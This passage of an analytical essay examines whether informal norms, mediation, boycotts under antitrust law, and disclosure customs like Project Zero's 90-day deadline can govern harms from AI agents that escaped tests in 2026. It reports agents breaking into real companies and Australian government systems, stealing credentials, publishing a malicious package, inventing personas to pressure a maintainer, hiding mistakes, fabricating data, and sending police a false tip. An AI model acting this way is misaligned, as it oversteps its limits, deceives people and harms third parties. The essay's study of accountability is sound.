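JAMS concedes that a compromise is no substitute for a public finding, and that mediation cannot replace a legally required report or settle the rights of people who do not take part. It also takes seriously the objection that the rest of the industry may learn nothing from a private settlement.

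The responsible firm may also refuse to settle. Conciliation in the diamond club worked so well partly because disputes could go to arbitrators if it failed. Dealers complained that the arbitrators were unpredictable and tended to split the difference, which Bernstein thinks encouraged dealers to settle on their own. Without a private judge, AI firms can only sue if mediation fails, and they would also need courts to enforce any commitments they signed. Mediation therefore costs less than a lawsuit but still depends on the threat of one, so a firm that has already ruled out suing will get less from it.

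The two firms could follow the cotton merchants' example and agree in advance on an arbitrator for each side, perhaps one named by the Frontier Model Forum and one by the Open Secure AI Alliance. No such arrangement exists, but they could make one without first forming an industry-wide association.

### Penalties that AI firms could impose

A judge's award still needs a penalty to enforce it. The obvious one is to cut off the responsible firm's access to other companies' AI models, but this hurts the wrong firms most. OpenAI builds its own models and could manage without Anthropic's, while a small company whose whole product runs on someone else's model could go out of business within weeks.

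Hosting gives a victim such as Hugging Face more leverage. Besides closing OpenAI's accounts, it could stop distributing OpenAI's files, though developers who rely on those files would suffer too. A cloud company could do far more damage by cutting off the computers a firm rents from it, but its contracts probably limit when it may do so, and the firm's customers would lose service too.

Firms could also stop sharing security intelligence with an offender, but this is probably the worst of the three options. A developer that no longer hears about new flaws is more likely to have another accident, which may harm someone who had no part in the dispute. Diamond dealers, by contrast, could shut out a cheat without making him more dangerous to strangers.

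A better penalty would fine the offender or damage its reputation without weakening anyone's defences. Members could pay a deposit on joining and forfeit it if they defied an award, or the group could publish the names of firms that had not paid. Both depend on firms signing up before they know whether they will be the victim or the culprit.

### Where antitrust law draws the line

American law generally lets a company decide by itself whom to do business with, but competitors who decide together can face antitrust suits. Most of the penalties that really hurt would require such joint decisions. In 1951 the diamond club faced an antitrust suit over its practice of refusing to deal with Germans after the Second World War, and it later added a bylaw against restraining trade.

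Richman describes how the Supreme Court has treated such boycotts. In *Klor's* (1959), a case about an agreement to block sales to one retailer, the Court said group boycotts were forbidden in themselves, so a judge need not ask whether they did any good. An earlier case, from 1941, is more worrying for AI firms. The Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of dress designers, had refused to sell to shops that also stocked copies of its members' designs. The Court ruled against the Guild and added that the boycott would have been illegal even if copying had been unlawful in every state. By that reasoning, a firm's failure to control its agents would not automatically entitle its competitors to boycott it together.

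Later cases were less strict. In *NYNEX* (1998) the Court said the strict rule covers only certain boycotts, and it accepted that a good effect on competition can matter. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) it declined to condemn a buying cooperative automatically for expelling a member, since a cooperative needs reasonable rules to function. But it was stricter with groups that have market power or exclusive control of something competitors need. The Court had applied a similar principle against the Associated Press in 1945, because its bylaws let members keep rival newspapers out of a news service those rivals could hardly compete without.

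The Frontier Model Forum is close to that second kind of group, because its members are some of the most powerful companies in AI and they compete with each other. If five of them agreed to cut off the sixth, a court would ask whether they were punishing a careless firm or crippling a rival, and they might be doing both.

Richman argues that the law should be more lenient toward boycotts that sustain a trade, and should weigh their benefits against their harms. His best argument is that diamond dealers have to enforce their own contracts because public courts cannot. AI firms would find it hard to make the same argument, because a court can order OpenAI to pay and seize its property if it doesn't. They would have to argue that courts are too slow or know too little about the technology, but that is true to some extent of nearly every industry.

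The firms could try to avoid an agreement. The diamond club posted a defaulter's picture, but its bylaws never required members to shun him, and each dealer decided for himself whether to trade with him. Richman doubts that this is a complete defence, because a court can infer an agreement from behaviour. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in one letter that named all eight. They all complied, and the Court found a conspiracy without any proof that they had talked to each other. It reasoned that none of them would have taken the risk alone. Later rulings require more than parallel behaviour, but a shared noticeboard of offenders is the kind of extra evidence a court might look for.

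The safest course is for each partner to decide alone, for its own reasons, whether to keep dealing with a firm that ignores its victims. A harmed firm should therefore be careful about how it seeks allies to raise *v*. It can publish an arbitrator's finding for other companies to read, but if it asks all the responsible firm's competitors to stop dealing with that firm, it may become a defendant itself.

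## Fourth test: do the parties agree on what is owed?

For a norm to work, both sides have to expect roughly the same response to a harm. Otherwise they cannot tell a fair offer from a refusal. When a diamond dealer failed to pay, everyone could work out what he owed because he and the seller had agreed a price, but OpenAI and Hugging Face had not agreed one for the July intrusion. OpenAI may have thought that help with the postmortem and a place in its access programme were a decent response, and Hugging Face may have thought them close to nothing. Neither company would have been breaking a rule that the other had accepted.

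The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people arrive at the same expectation without discussing it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he describes asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not arranged a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon's only advantage over one o'clock is that each person expects the other to think of it. Economists call such an answer a focal point. Bargains also have focal points. If two people separately claim shares of $100, and receive them only if the claims total no more than $100, nearly everyone claims $50.

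In July 2026 there was no obvious answer to what OpenAI owed. It could have apologised and done nothing more, paid for the clean-up, or given the $100 million of computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, requested. Paying for the clean-up looks like the most natural choice, since a victim can document the cost and the same rule would suit any other case. But Delangue had not asked for that, and no earlier case had set that precedent.

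### Why bystanders need a public answer

Other firms have the same difficulty when they decide whether to punish a refusal. Hadfield and Weingast (2012) analyse it in *What is Law?* using the example of a seller who deals separately with two buyers. The seller can sometimes save money by cutting a corner, and whether this harms a buyer depends on circumstances that only that buyer understands. Only a boycott by both buyers would deter the seller, but boycotting costs each of them money, and neither cares what happens to the other.

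The buyers will still act together if they classify the same conduct as wrong and each gains something by joining in. A buyer who joins a boycott gains future protection by showing the other buyer that the joint threat still works. If one buyer stays out, the other concludes that joint punishment is finished, and the seller can then cut corners with both.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the first condition. Suppose that cutting ties with a firm costs each of two partners $5 million, and that preserving the joint threat is worth $8 million to each, but only if both cut ties. A partner who thinks the other will join with probability *p* expects to gain 8*p* − 5, in millions of dollars, so it joins only if *p* is above 5/8, or 62.5%. A partner could be quite sure that the firm had behaved badly and still do nothing because it doubted that the other partner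 agreed. A well-known custom or a public ruling raises *p* for both partners at once.

Hadfield and Weingast call the source of such rulings a "common logic". A merchants' guild, village elders or a supreme court can supply one without needing the power to punish anyone. In their model, it must be general, stable, impersonal and open to people whose complaints don't fit the existing categories. Hugging Face would have needed that openness. But Hadfield and Weingast prove only that such an order can sustain itself. They don't explain how one begins, which they leave to later work. The history of business customs is more helpful on that question.

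### Cancelled orders and scrapped steel

The classic evidence on how companies settle disputes without the law comes from Macaulay's *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963). Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin.

Under contract law, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller's expenses so far plus the lost profit. All ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses, such as scrapped steel. All 17 sales staff said they often had to accept this. So both sides knew what a buyer owed for cancelling, and it was less than the law required. One lawyer told Macaulay that his clients objected when he called a cancellation a breach of contract, because they did not think they had done anything wrong.

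Clear contracts cannot explain this. A packaging manufacturer sampled its orders from four different years and found that roughly 60% to 75% had no contract or no agreed terms. Yet serious disputes were rare. Only five of twelve purchasing agents had ever been in a contract dispute in which lawyers represented both sides, and none had been through a trial.

Macaulay thought businesses could manage this way because there was little room for honest misunderstanding. Most products had a standard description, buyers could test what arrived, and the people writing the specifications knew the customs of the trade. The fear of losing future orders did the rest. Where a sale was riskier, firms took more care. Makers of special industrial machines, who had a large part of their capital tied up in each one, negotiated detailed contracts. (Macaulay warned that his sample might be badly biased, since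 he did not choose it systematically and it included many machinery makers.)

He also noticed that legal rights affected negotiations even when nobody mentioned them. A company demanding something that both sides conceded was its right was in a different position from one "begging for a favor". Hugging Face's request for computing power was much closer to a favour.

AI firms probably resemble the innovative companies in *Scaffolding*. About fifty years after Macaulay, Hadfield and Bozovic put similar questions to thirty California businesses for that paper. Two-fifths of them, all small, did not consider themselves innovative, and their answers matched those Macaulay got in Wisconsin. The others described a relationship that was important to developing something new. They also avoided the courts, but they wrote detailed contracts and consulted them constantly. One electronics executive who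 had never expected to end up in court said, "I cite contracts all the time."

Hadfield and Bozovic argue that new products have no established customs, so the partners use the contract to settle what counts as a breach. They then enforce the contract informally, by threatening to leave or to tell others. *Do Networks Govern Contracts?* suggests that firms also use formal contracts because the contacts that spread news of a firm's reputation can leak its technical secrets. It finds that firms in innovative markets use formal contracts more as they become better connected. On either account, two AI firms should not rely on custom to settle what they owe each other.

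### Lawyers who taught the customs

Macaulay's businessmen liked to keep lawyers out of disputes, but *The Hired Gun as Facilitator* (Suchman and Cahill, 1996) argues that lawyers in Silicon Valley helped to prevent them. Its evidence is about 25 interviews with lawyers, entrepreneurs and venture capitalists from the summer of 1991.

The lawyers took on some of the risk. For example, they signed letters assuring investors that a start-up's legal affairs were in order, which exposed their own firms to lawsuits if the letters were wrong. They taught newcomers how people in the Valley did business and turned away clients who seemed unlikely to cooperate. They also brought local customs into the wider legal system by writing handbooks and advising regulators.

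This worked partly because fewer than ten law firms did most of the Valley's high-technology work. Lawyers often represented a start-up in one deal and an investor in the next, and so faced demands they had earlier made themselves. Suchman and Cahill's material suggests that standard terms are most likely to seem natural and fair under these conditions. *Startup Lawyers at the Outskirts* (Cable 2014) describes lawyers promoting the same terms far from California.

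A few law firms that advised both harmed and responsible AI companies could play a similar role. But a start-up and its investor both want the deal to go through, while two companies dealing with an intrusion may end up in court. *How Attorneys Are Harming Cybersecurity Incident Response* (Schneier 2023) describes how lawyers can make the response to an intrusion worse. Silicon Valley's lawyers were good at spreading customs, but some customs had to exist first, since the lawyers seem to have started turning clients away only after the community had standards to judge them by.

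### Patent truces and a royalty dispute

Technology companies have also seen an understanding of this sort fail. A computer or chip uses thousands of inventions, many of them covered by competitors' patents. For decades, large manufacturers dealt with this by cross-licensing, in which two firms let each other use their patents for some years and the one with the weaker collection pays the difference. Each firm could have sued the other but knew it would be sued in return.

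The smartphone upset this balance by bringing companies that valued patents differently into competition. Older phone makers owned patents on radio technology, which they had promised to license on reasonable terms. Apple's most valuable patents covered the look and behaviour of its phone, and it wanted competitors to stop copying these features more than it wanted licence fees. Nokia sued Apple in 2009, and Apple sued HTC in 2010 and Samsung in 2011. A jury awarded Apple about $1 billion against Samsung in 2012, and the two companies did not settle until 2018.

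In a related case, two firms agreed on a principle but not on the amount owed under it. Motorola had promised to license certain patents on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, and Microsoft accepted that it owed a reasonable royalty. Microsoft estimated that Motorola was demanding about $4 billion a year. In 2013 a judge set the royalty at about $1.8 million a year, less than a two-thousandth of that estimate. If AI firms agree only that a responsible firm should "make good", they could disagree just as widely about how much it owes.

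Cross-licensing survived, and Apple and HTC ended their dispute with a ten-year licence. But it works best between firms that are equally exposed to each other, unlike OpenAI and Hugging Face.

### How long it took to agree on ninety days

The closest precedent for AI firms is the disclosure of software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw in another company's product has to decide whom to tell. If only the company is told, it may do nothing, and its customers stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. But announcing the flaw publicly can let criminals use it before a fix exists. The industry took more than twenty years to reach the answer that is now widely accepted.

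After the Morris worm of 1988, the American government funded the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The center took reports of software flaws in confidence, passed them to the maker and generally published nothing until a fix was ready. Many researchers complained that makers were using the secrecy to avoid fixing the flaws. In 1993 some of these researchers began posting full details to a new mailing list called Bugtraq.

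Vendors and security researchers each thought the other irresponsible. In 2001, after worms such as Code Red exploited flaws that researchers had described in public, Microsoft security manager Scott Culp accused researchers of "information anarchy". In 2005, Cisco sued the researcher Michael Lynn for giving a talk about a flaw in its routers.

Meanwhile the argument slowly shifted from whether to publish flaws to how long to wait. Google's security team proposed a limit in July 2010, weeks after one of its engineers had published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it to Microsoft. That August the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the makers, announced a much longer limit.

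| Year | Who set or proposed the deadline | Time before publication |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | CERT Coordination Center | 45 days |
| 2010 | Google's security team | 60 days |
| 2010 | Zero Day Initiative | 180 days |
| 2014 | Google's Project Zero | 90 days |

The last of these became the usual reference point. Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. From 2014 it told makers that it would publish each flaw after 90 days, whether or not they had fixed it. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix. Microsoft had asked it to wait and protested publicly. Google kept the deadline but soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for makers with a fix on the way. Before the deadline was introduced, some makers had taken more than six months to fix flaws. By 2020, Project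 Zero reported that makers were fixing nearly 98% of them within the deadline.

There is nothing special about 90 days, and CERT had been using 45 for fourteen years. The 90-day deadline probably prevailed because Project Zero applied it publicly, hundreds of times, to everyone, including Google. That is close to the general, stable and impersonal rule in Hadfield and Weingast's model. Project Zero could also enforce the deadline by itself, by publishing the vulnerability.

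Legal protection for researchers came later still. Companies began to publish "safe harbour" policies, promising not to sue people who followed their rules for finding and reporting flaws. The US Justice Department issued guidance on such policies in 2017, and in 2022 it told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith research. Project Zero's deadline came 21 years after Bugtraq started, and the instruction to prosecutors came after 29 years.

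AI firms may be quicker, since they already know this history and employ people who took part in it. OpenAI followed the custom in July, when it told the software's maker about the flaws its agents had found. But the custom relies on an outsider who knows about the flaw and can publish it. After an agent gets loose, often only the firm that was running it knows. The custom also covers only the timing of disclosure. Software makers now often pay the people who find flaws, but three decades of argument have not produced a custom of paying the customers those flaws exposed.

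### What firms now expect after an incident

Since July, AI firms have begun to treat disclosure as something they owe. OpenAI's first admission is weak evidence of this, because the company "likely felt forced to disclose" once Hugging Face had gone public (*Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack*). Its later disclosures are better evidence, because most of the incidents had no obvious victim who could have exposed them. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe models that hid mistakes, invented missing data and uploaded files to public websites. Anthropic also published accounts of its own models' misconduct.

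OpenAI also set itself deadlines in September. It will report a simple case within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, will take longer, and OpenAI set no deadline for them. A company in Hugging Face's position therefore benefits least from the deadlines. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no explicit disclosure standards and that OpenAI hoped to help shape them.

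Firms are also coming under pressure to brief the victim directly. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that by 10 October OpenAI had given Canadian officials an initial briefing about failed attempts to hack a government archive's website. Transluce, the research lab that discovered the attempts, was not confident that OpenAI's agents had made them.

Ellickson identified norms by looking at what happens to people who break them, and two late disclosures provide some evidence of this kind. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Apologising for the delay makes sense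 only if OpenAI thinks others were entitled to hear sooner.

Google, by contrast, took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked it for comment. Nobody seems to have settled whether the developer or the lab running the test should disclose such incidents. The public also can't assume that firms will find and report every incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that some recent ones came to light through independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators.

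### An apology that sells the product

Disclosure is weaker evidence of a norm if the firm profits from disclosing. Klonick (2026), a law professor, argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI's July apology "doubles as an advertisement", because the company presented its failure to control its models as proof of how capable they were. Even the remedy brought the victim into a programme for using OpenAI's models. Klonick borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for warnings about a technology that accept its makers' grandest claims. She thinks this framing pushes lawmakers towards kill switches for overpowerful machines, when the actual problem was that the company had turned off its safeguards and not sealed its test properly.

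Others had the same suspicion. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who said that if he had committed a felony hack, lawyers rather than his marketing team would have written his press release.

Klonick does not claim that OpenAI staged the intrusion, and she accepts that people who had long warned about such an event could plausibly feel vindicated. Some writers would defend OpenAI, or at least its alarm, more strongly. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied. Fortune (2026) published the argument that the best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent such behaviour. If so, a statement that stressed the models' abilities may have been accurate as well as flattering.

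The marketing value of disclosure helps the norm by encouraging firms to disclose more, but it gives them the most reason to do so when the story makes their models look impressive. OpenAI's September list is reassuring in this respect, because it is hard to see how a company could attract customers by announcing that its model had fabricated earnings figures.

### Traces, payment and fault

The firms have not agreed on how much a responsible firm must reveal. OpenAI reported the July intrusion to the European Union's AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI also let Wijk and colleagues read the agents' transcripts, but one visit by outsiders does not establish a custom. OpenAI may have had a good reason not to publish the traces in full, since they could help someone repeat the attack. As is the custom with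 software flaws, a firm could give the traces to trusted researchers at once and publish them when the flaws are fixed.

Admitting fault is further from becoming normal. OpenAI has conceded particular mistakes, and Chen told Fried and Sabin that the incidents came partly from weak security controls and partly from models improving faster than expected. But it apologised to Australia for how it handled the breach, which is a smaller admission than accepting blame for the breach itself. Its caution is understandable, because investigators could use an admission against it. Nguyen and colleagues count a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general among those looking into the Hugging Face intrusion. Schneier raised the idea of shielding companies from liability if they publish what went wrong, as happens with air disasters. That would make candour less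 risky, but it could also weaken the victim's bargaining position by removing their legal claim.

No payment to a victim of these incidents has come to light, and no custom of paying has appeared. If the next firm responsible for such an incident looks at how firms responded in 2026, it will learn that it should own up quickly, brief the victim and perhaps let outsiders investigate, but it could reasonably conclude that it need not pay.

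Firms that want a different answer would do well to agree on it before the next incident. They could follow Macaulay's manufacturers, among whom a buyer who cancelled paid for the scrapped steel but not for the lost profit. AI firms would similarly pay the documented cost of the clean-up, including outside specialists and staff time, but leave out claims that are harder to document, such as damage to reputation. This would undercompensate some victims, but both sides could check the sum. Companies that already do business together could write the rule into their existing contracts, along with a deadline for telling the victim. They could then refer to it in arguments they never expect to take to court, as Hadfield and Bozovic's innovators did with their contracts.

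## Fifth test: is anyone harmed who is outside the group?

Ellickson found that when a Shasta County rancher's cow ate a neighbour's grass, the two usually settled the matter by telephone. But drivers and ranchers generally turned to insurers and lawyers when a car hit a cow on the road. The ranchers were the same people in both kinds of dispute, so the difference has to come from the other party.

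A driver passing through the county had no fence to share with the rancher, no water to trade and no mutual friends to gossip with. The losses were also bigger. A summer's grazing could not make up for a wrecked car or a broken leg, and the insurers who paid for such losses wanted to know who was legally at fault. Liability depended on whether the rancher had been careless, but local people wrongly believed that on open range "the motorist buys the cow". That belief suited cattle owners because it put the loss on motorists.

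An *outsider* is a harmed person who has no continuing dealings with the responsible firm and no standing in its group. In the inequality from the second test, R ≤ qδv/(1 − δ), *v* is zero or close to it for an outsider. If *v* is zero, the right-hand side is also zero, so refusing costs the firm less than paying even one dollar, no matter how likely the refusal is to become known.

A little business between the harmed party and the responsible firm barely helps. Suppose a small software company buys subscriptions that earn the responsible firm $1,000 a year. With δ at 0.9 and exposure certain, losing that customer costs the firm $9,000. If the company spent $200,000 cleaning up after the firm's agent, its threat to leave would give the firm reason to pay at most $9,000, less than 5% of the bill. The company would depend on the law, or on somebody else caring enough to act, to recover the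 rest.

### Strangers whom agents reached in 2026

Anthropic began searching its old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, and by the next day had found three intrusions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had asked Claude, its family of models, to find hidden data in simulated networks and had told the models they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the tests.

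In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model stole its credentials and used them to get further into its systems. The model had not known this company existed when it uploaded the package. In the remaining case, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised the company was real.

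Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, three days after finding the intrusions, although the earliest intrusion dated from April. It reached two of them and offered to help with repairs, and was still trying to reach the third when it published its report on 30 July. The report mentions no payment to anyone, and no notice to the owners of the other 14 systems that had run the package.

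Another victim waited longer than the others, going more than six months without knowing about the intrusion. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic's first search missed this intrusion, which happened in January. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR to review. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as bad. By 9 September it had notified everyone affected.

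The responsible body can also be a government one, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems through an anonymity network. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

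Victims of such a test could easily find three organisations blaming one another. Anthropic and OpenAI had built the models, but AISI ran them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) points out that AISI had also deliberately given them internet access. AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Before publishing its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, it told GitHub, the site where the agents had been active. AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left there and notified the users the agents had dealt with. AISI said it had found no resulting harm in the real world. This is a narrow view of harm, since at least one maintainer had to fend off fake personas.

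OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) dates the company's intrusions in Australia to June. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes OpenAI's account of the task that led to them. A model had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It had trouble getting the figure, so it found a way into the non-public part of a Medicare statistics service run by Services Australia, where it ran commands and took internal files and credentials, but no patient records. OpenAI's review also found activity on the websites of three other Australian public bodies.

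Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the Medicare intrusion by OpenAI's model to 18 June. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI discovered it in mid-August and gave notice on 10 September. Waiting to finish the investigation may have produced a fuller account, but it was a poor way to warn someone whose credentials had been stolen.

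The offers came after Albanese made the matter public on 23 September. OpenAI apologised and committed money for cyber defences and a local response task force (The Straits Times, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Altman, the chief executive, did not attend (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Australia got more than Hugging Face had by the end of August, but although Australia is outside the AI industry, it has a great deal of leverage because its parliament can regulate OpenAI. An ordinary outsider should not expect the same treatment.

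Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the last case, which involved no break-in. In a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model sent the Philadelphia police a tip saying it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the site gave no description.

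The tip arrived on 18 July, went into spam and never reached investigators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) has the fullest timeline. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September. Press reports say it told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, but Anthropic's report says it shared the finding on 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

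| Victim | Who told the victim | Wait since the harm | Wait since discovery | What the responsible body offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations that Claude entered | Anthropic | Since April, for the earliest | 3 days, or longer for the one it could not reach | Help with repairs |
| GitHub and some of its users | AISI, partly through GitHub | Under two weeks | A week at most | Removal of what the agents had left |
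| Services Australia | OpenAI | 12 weeks | About 4 weeks | An apology, money for cyber defences and a task force |
| Philadelphia police | Anthropic | 81 or 82 days | 9 or 10 days | A meeting and a published account |

Except at AISI, most of the delay came before anyone at the responsible body knew there was anything to report. A norm of prompt notice doesn't shorten that part of the delay, because a firm can only be expected to report what it has found. The norm may even give a careless firm a reason to look less often.

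### People behind a harmed firm

In all of these cases the agents reached the victims' own systems or sent them something. When an agent harms a firm, it also affects people it never contacts, by interfering with data the firm holds for them or services it provides to them.

A small case shows how easily people outside the group can be overlooked. In August 2026 ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user a place, and could not undo this. The gym and the user could settle the matter with an apology and a promise, but the customer who lost the place might never learn why.

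Much more was at stake in Philadelphia. The police received the false tip, but they said in a statement published in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". If investigators had taken the tip seriously, it could have raised a family's hopes or sent detectives after an innocent person. Anthropic could apologise to the police department without ever speaking to the family or the person wrongly suspected.

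When two firms settle, usually only the harmed firm has any reason to speak for its users, and it shares only some of their interests. The harmed firm and its users both want the responsible firm to fix the fault. The users also want to know what the agent took, so that they can change passwords or warn others. But if the harmed firm tells them, it may lose customers and face claims. The responsible firm would also prefer silence, so both firms can gain from a deal that leaves the users worse off.

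Suppose a hosting company expects to lose $2 million in business if it announces an intrusion, and the responsible firm offers it $1 million to keep quiet. The company is $3 million better off accepting than going public without compensation. Its users, whose passwords a criminal may have found, get none of the money and no warning. Every American state requires firms to notify people when someone steals certain kinds of personal data, which would prevent many such deals. Those laws generally do not cover a developer's private code or a research dataset, which are what agents have mostly targeted.

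Hugging Face behaved much better than the company in this example. It warned its users promptly, and Delangue made his $100 million request on behalf of the site's community. A firm that depends on its users' trust has good reason to speak for them. But nothing in the two companies' accounts suggests that the owners of the five customer datasets took part in the talks, and the $100 million would have gone towards future defences for everyone, including people whose data no agent had read.

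Third parties sometimes alert victims or speak for them. GitHub helped to notify its users. ABC News reports that Transluce told the Canadian government on 28 September about suspected hacking attempts on its archives in May and June. Albanese spoke for Australians, and officials elsewhere can sue on the public's behalf. But victims cannot count on any of these parties noticing the harm. JAMS is right that mediation cannot settle the rights of people who take no part in it, but those people can do little with their rights if they do not know that anything has happened to them.

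### A norm that employees paid for

Two firms may simply fail to think about outsiders. Some of Silicon Valley's best-known companies went further and followed a rule that worked by holding outsiders back.

In September 2010 the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over promises not to "cold call" one another's staff. Cold calling means approaching people who have not applied for a job. The earliest promise dated from about 2005. Cold calls matter to skilled employees even if they never move, because they can learn from an outside offer what they are worth and use it to get a rise.

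The arrangement worked very well as a way for companies to govern themselves. The executives knew each other, and Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, sat on Apple's board. When a Google recruiter approached an Apple engineer in 2007, Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, complained to Schmidt, and Google dismissed the recruiter. Jobs also proposed a similar understanding to Palm, a maker of handheld devices. Palm's chief executive, Ed Colligan, refused and told him it was "likely illegal". Jobs suggested that Colligan look at Apple's patents before making a final decision.

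The companies therefore had repeated dealings, quick news of violations and ways to punish them, so they met the first test about as well as any close-knit firms could. The companies' employees could not object to the rule because they did not know about it, and no company had a reason to complain on their behalf.

The six companies settled with the Justice Department on the day it sued. They agreed to stop, but paid no fine and gave their employees nothing. The employees had to bring their own class action, which also named the film company Lucasfilm and covered about 64,000 people. Three of the companies settled for $20 million. In 2014 the judge, Lucy Koh, rejected a further settlement of $324.5 million as too low, although the employees' lawyers had agreed to it. She approved $415 million in 2015. The settlements totaled less than $7,000 a person before lawyers' fees, about ten years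 after the first promises.

This is consistent with Ellickson's hypothesis that a close-knit group's norms serve the welfare of its members, but not necessarily that of anyone else. It also shows that a firm's employees can be outside the group that makes the rule, which here consisted of a few executives.

AI developers could reach a similar understanding about their agents. Any of them may run a test that escapes, and each would rather avoid the publicity. If two of them agreed to repair each other's systems and tell nobody, both would gain, but their customers would not learn of the risk or other firms of the flaw. There is no sign that any developers have done this, and what Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 is evidence against it. But the no-recruitment promises lasted for years without becoming public, so the lack of evidence is only weak reassurance.

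### Does public reputation protect outsiders?

As the second test showed, fear of losing its victims' business can hardly explain why Anthropic disclosed its intrusions. Yet the company searched for victims and kept searching after the disclosure.

People who trust informal norms can explain this by firms' concern for their reputation, since the goodwill of customers, staff and officials is worth far more to a firm than any one victim's business. Anthropic's July report fits this explanation fairly well. In it, Anthropic praised OpenAI for disclosing, then listed how its own incidents differed, first that it had found them itself through a proactive review. That reads like a company competing to look candid. Conscience or fear of regulation would also explain this conduct, and we can't tell from the reports which motive was behind it.

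Whatever the motive, outsiders have benefited. By October, OpenAI had blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, and Anthropic had turned it off for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring worked. These measures protect outsiders better than an apology, and they must slow both companies' research.

Reputation can only respond to what becomes public, however, and the responsible firm has a large say in that. It partly sets its own *q* by deciding which events count as incidents. OpenAI discussed what it called the "wiki incident" only after a Reuters story, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Google disclosed its Gemini intrusions only after a newspaper asked about them. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI judged one of the four Australian cases, at the Australian Institute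 of Health and Welfare, too minor to meet its criterion for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". But according to the statement Gibson quotes, agents had also tried and failed to get round the institute's access controls.

Publicity may also become a weaker deterrent as incidents accumulate. Suppose, using invented figures, that news of a firm ignoring a stranger would cost it $1 million a year in goodwill, and that the chance of such news is 5%. With δ at 0.9, refusing costs an expected $450,000, so the firm would cover a $200,000 clean-up. If readers grow used to such stories and the next one costs only $100,000 a year, the expected cost falls to $45,000 and the firm would refuse. A small company that nobody has heard of may have no public goodwill to lose.

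A firm's reputation also depends on what outsiders can see. They can see that it has published a report, but seldom what it did for the victim. In October Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both are good reasons, but they mean that outsiders cannot ask those organisations whether they were satisfied, and a firm earns the same credit for candour either way. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who welcomed Anthropic's disclosure and said it showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

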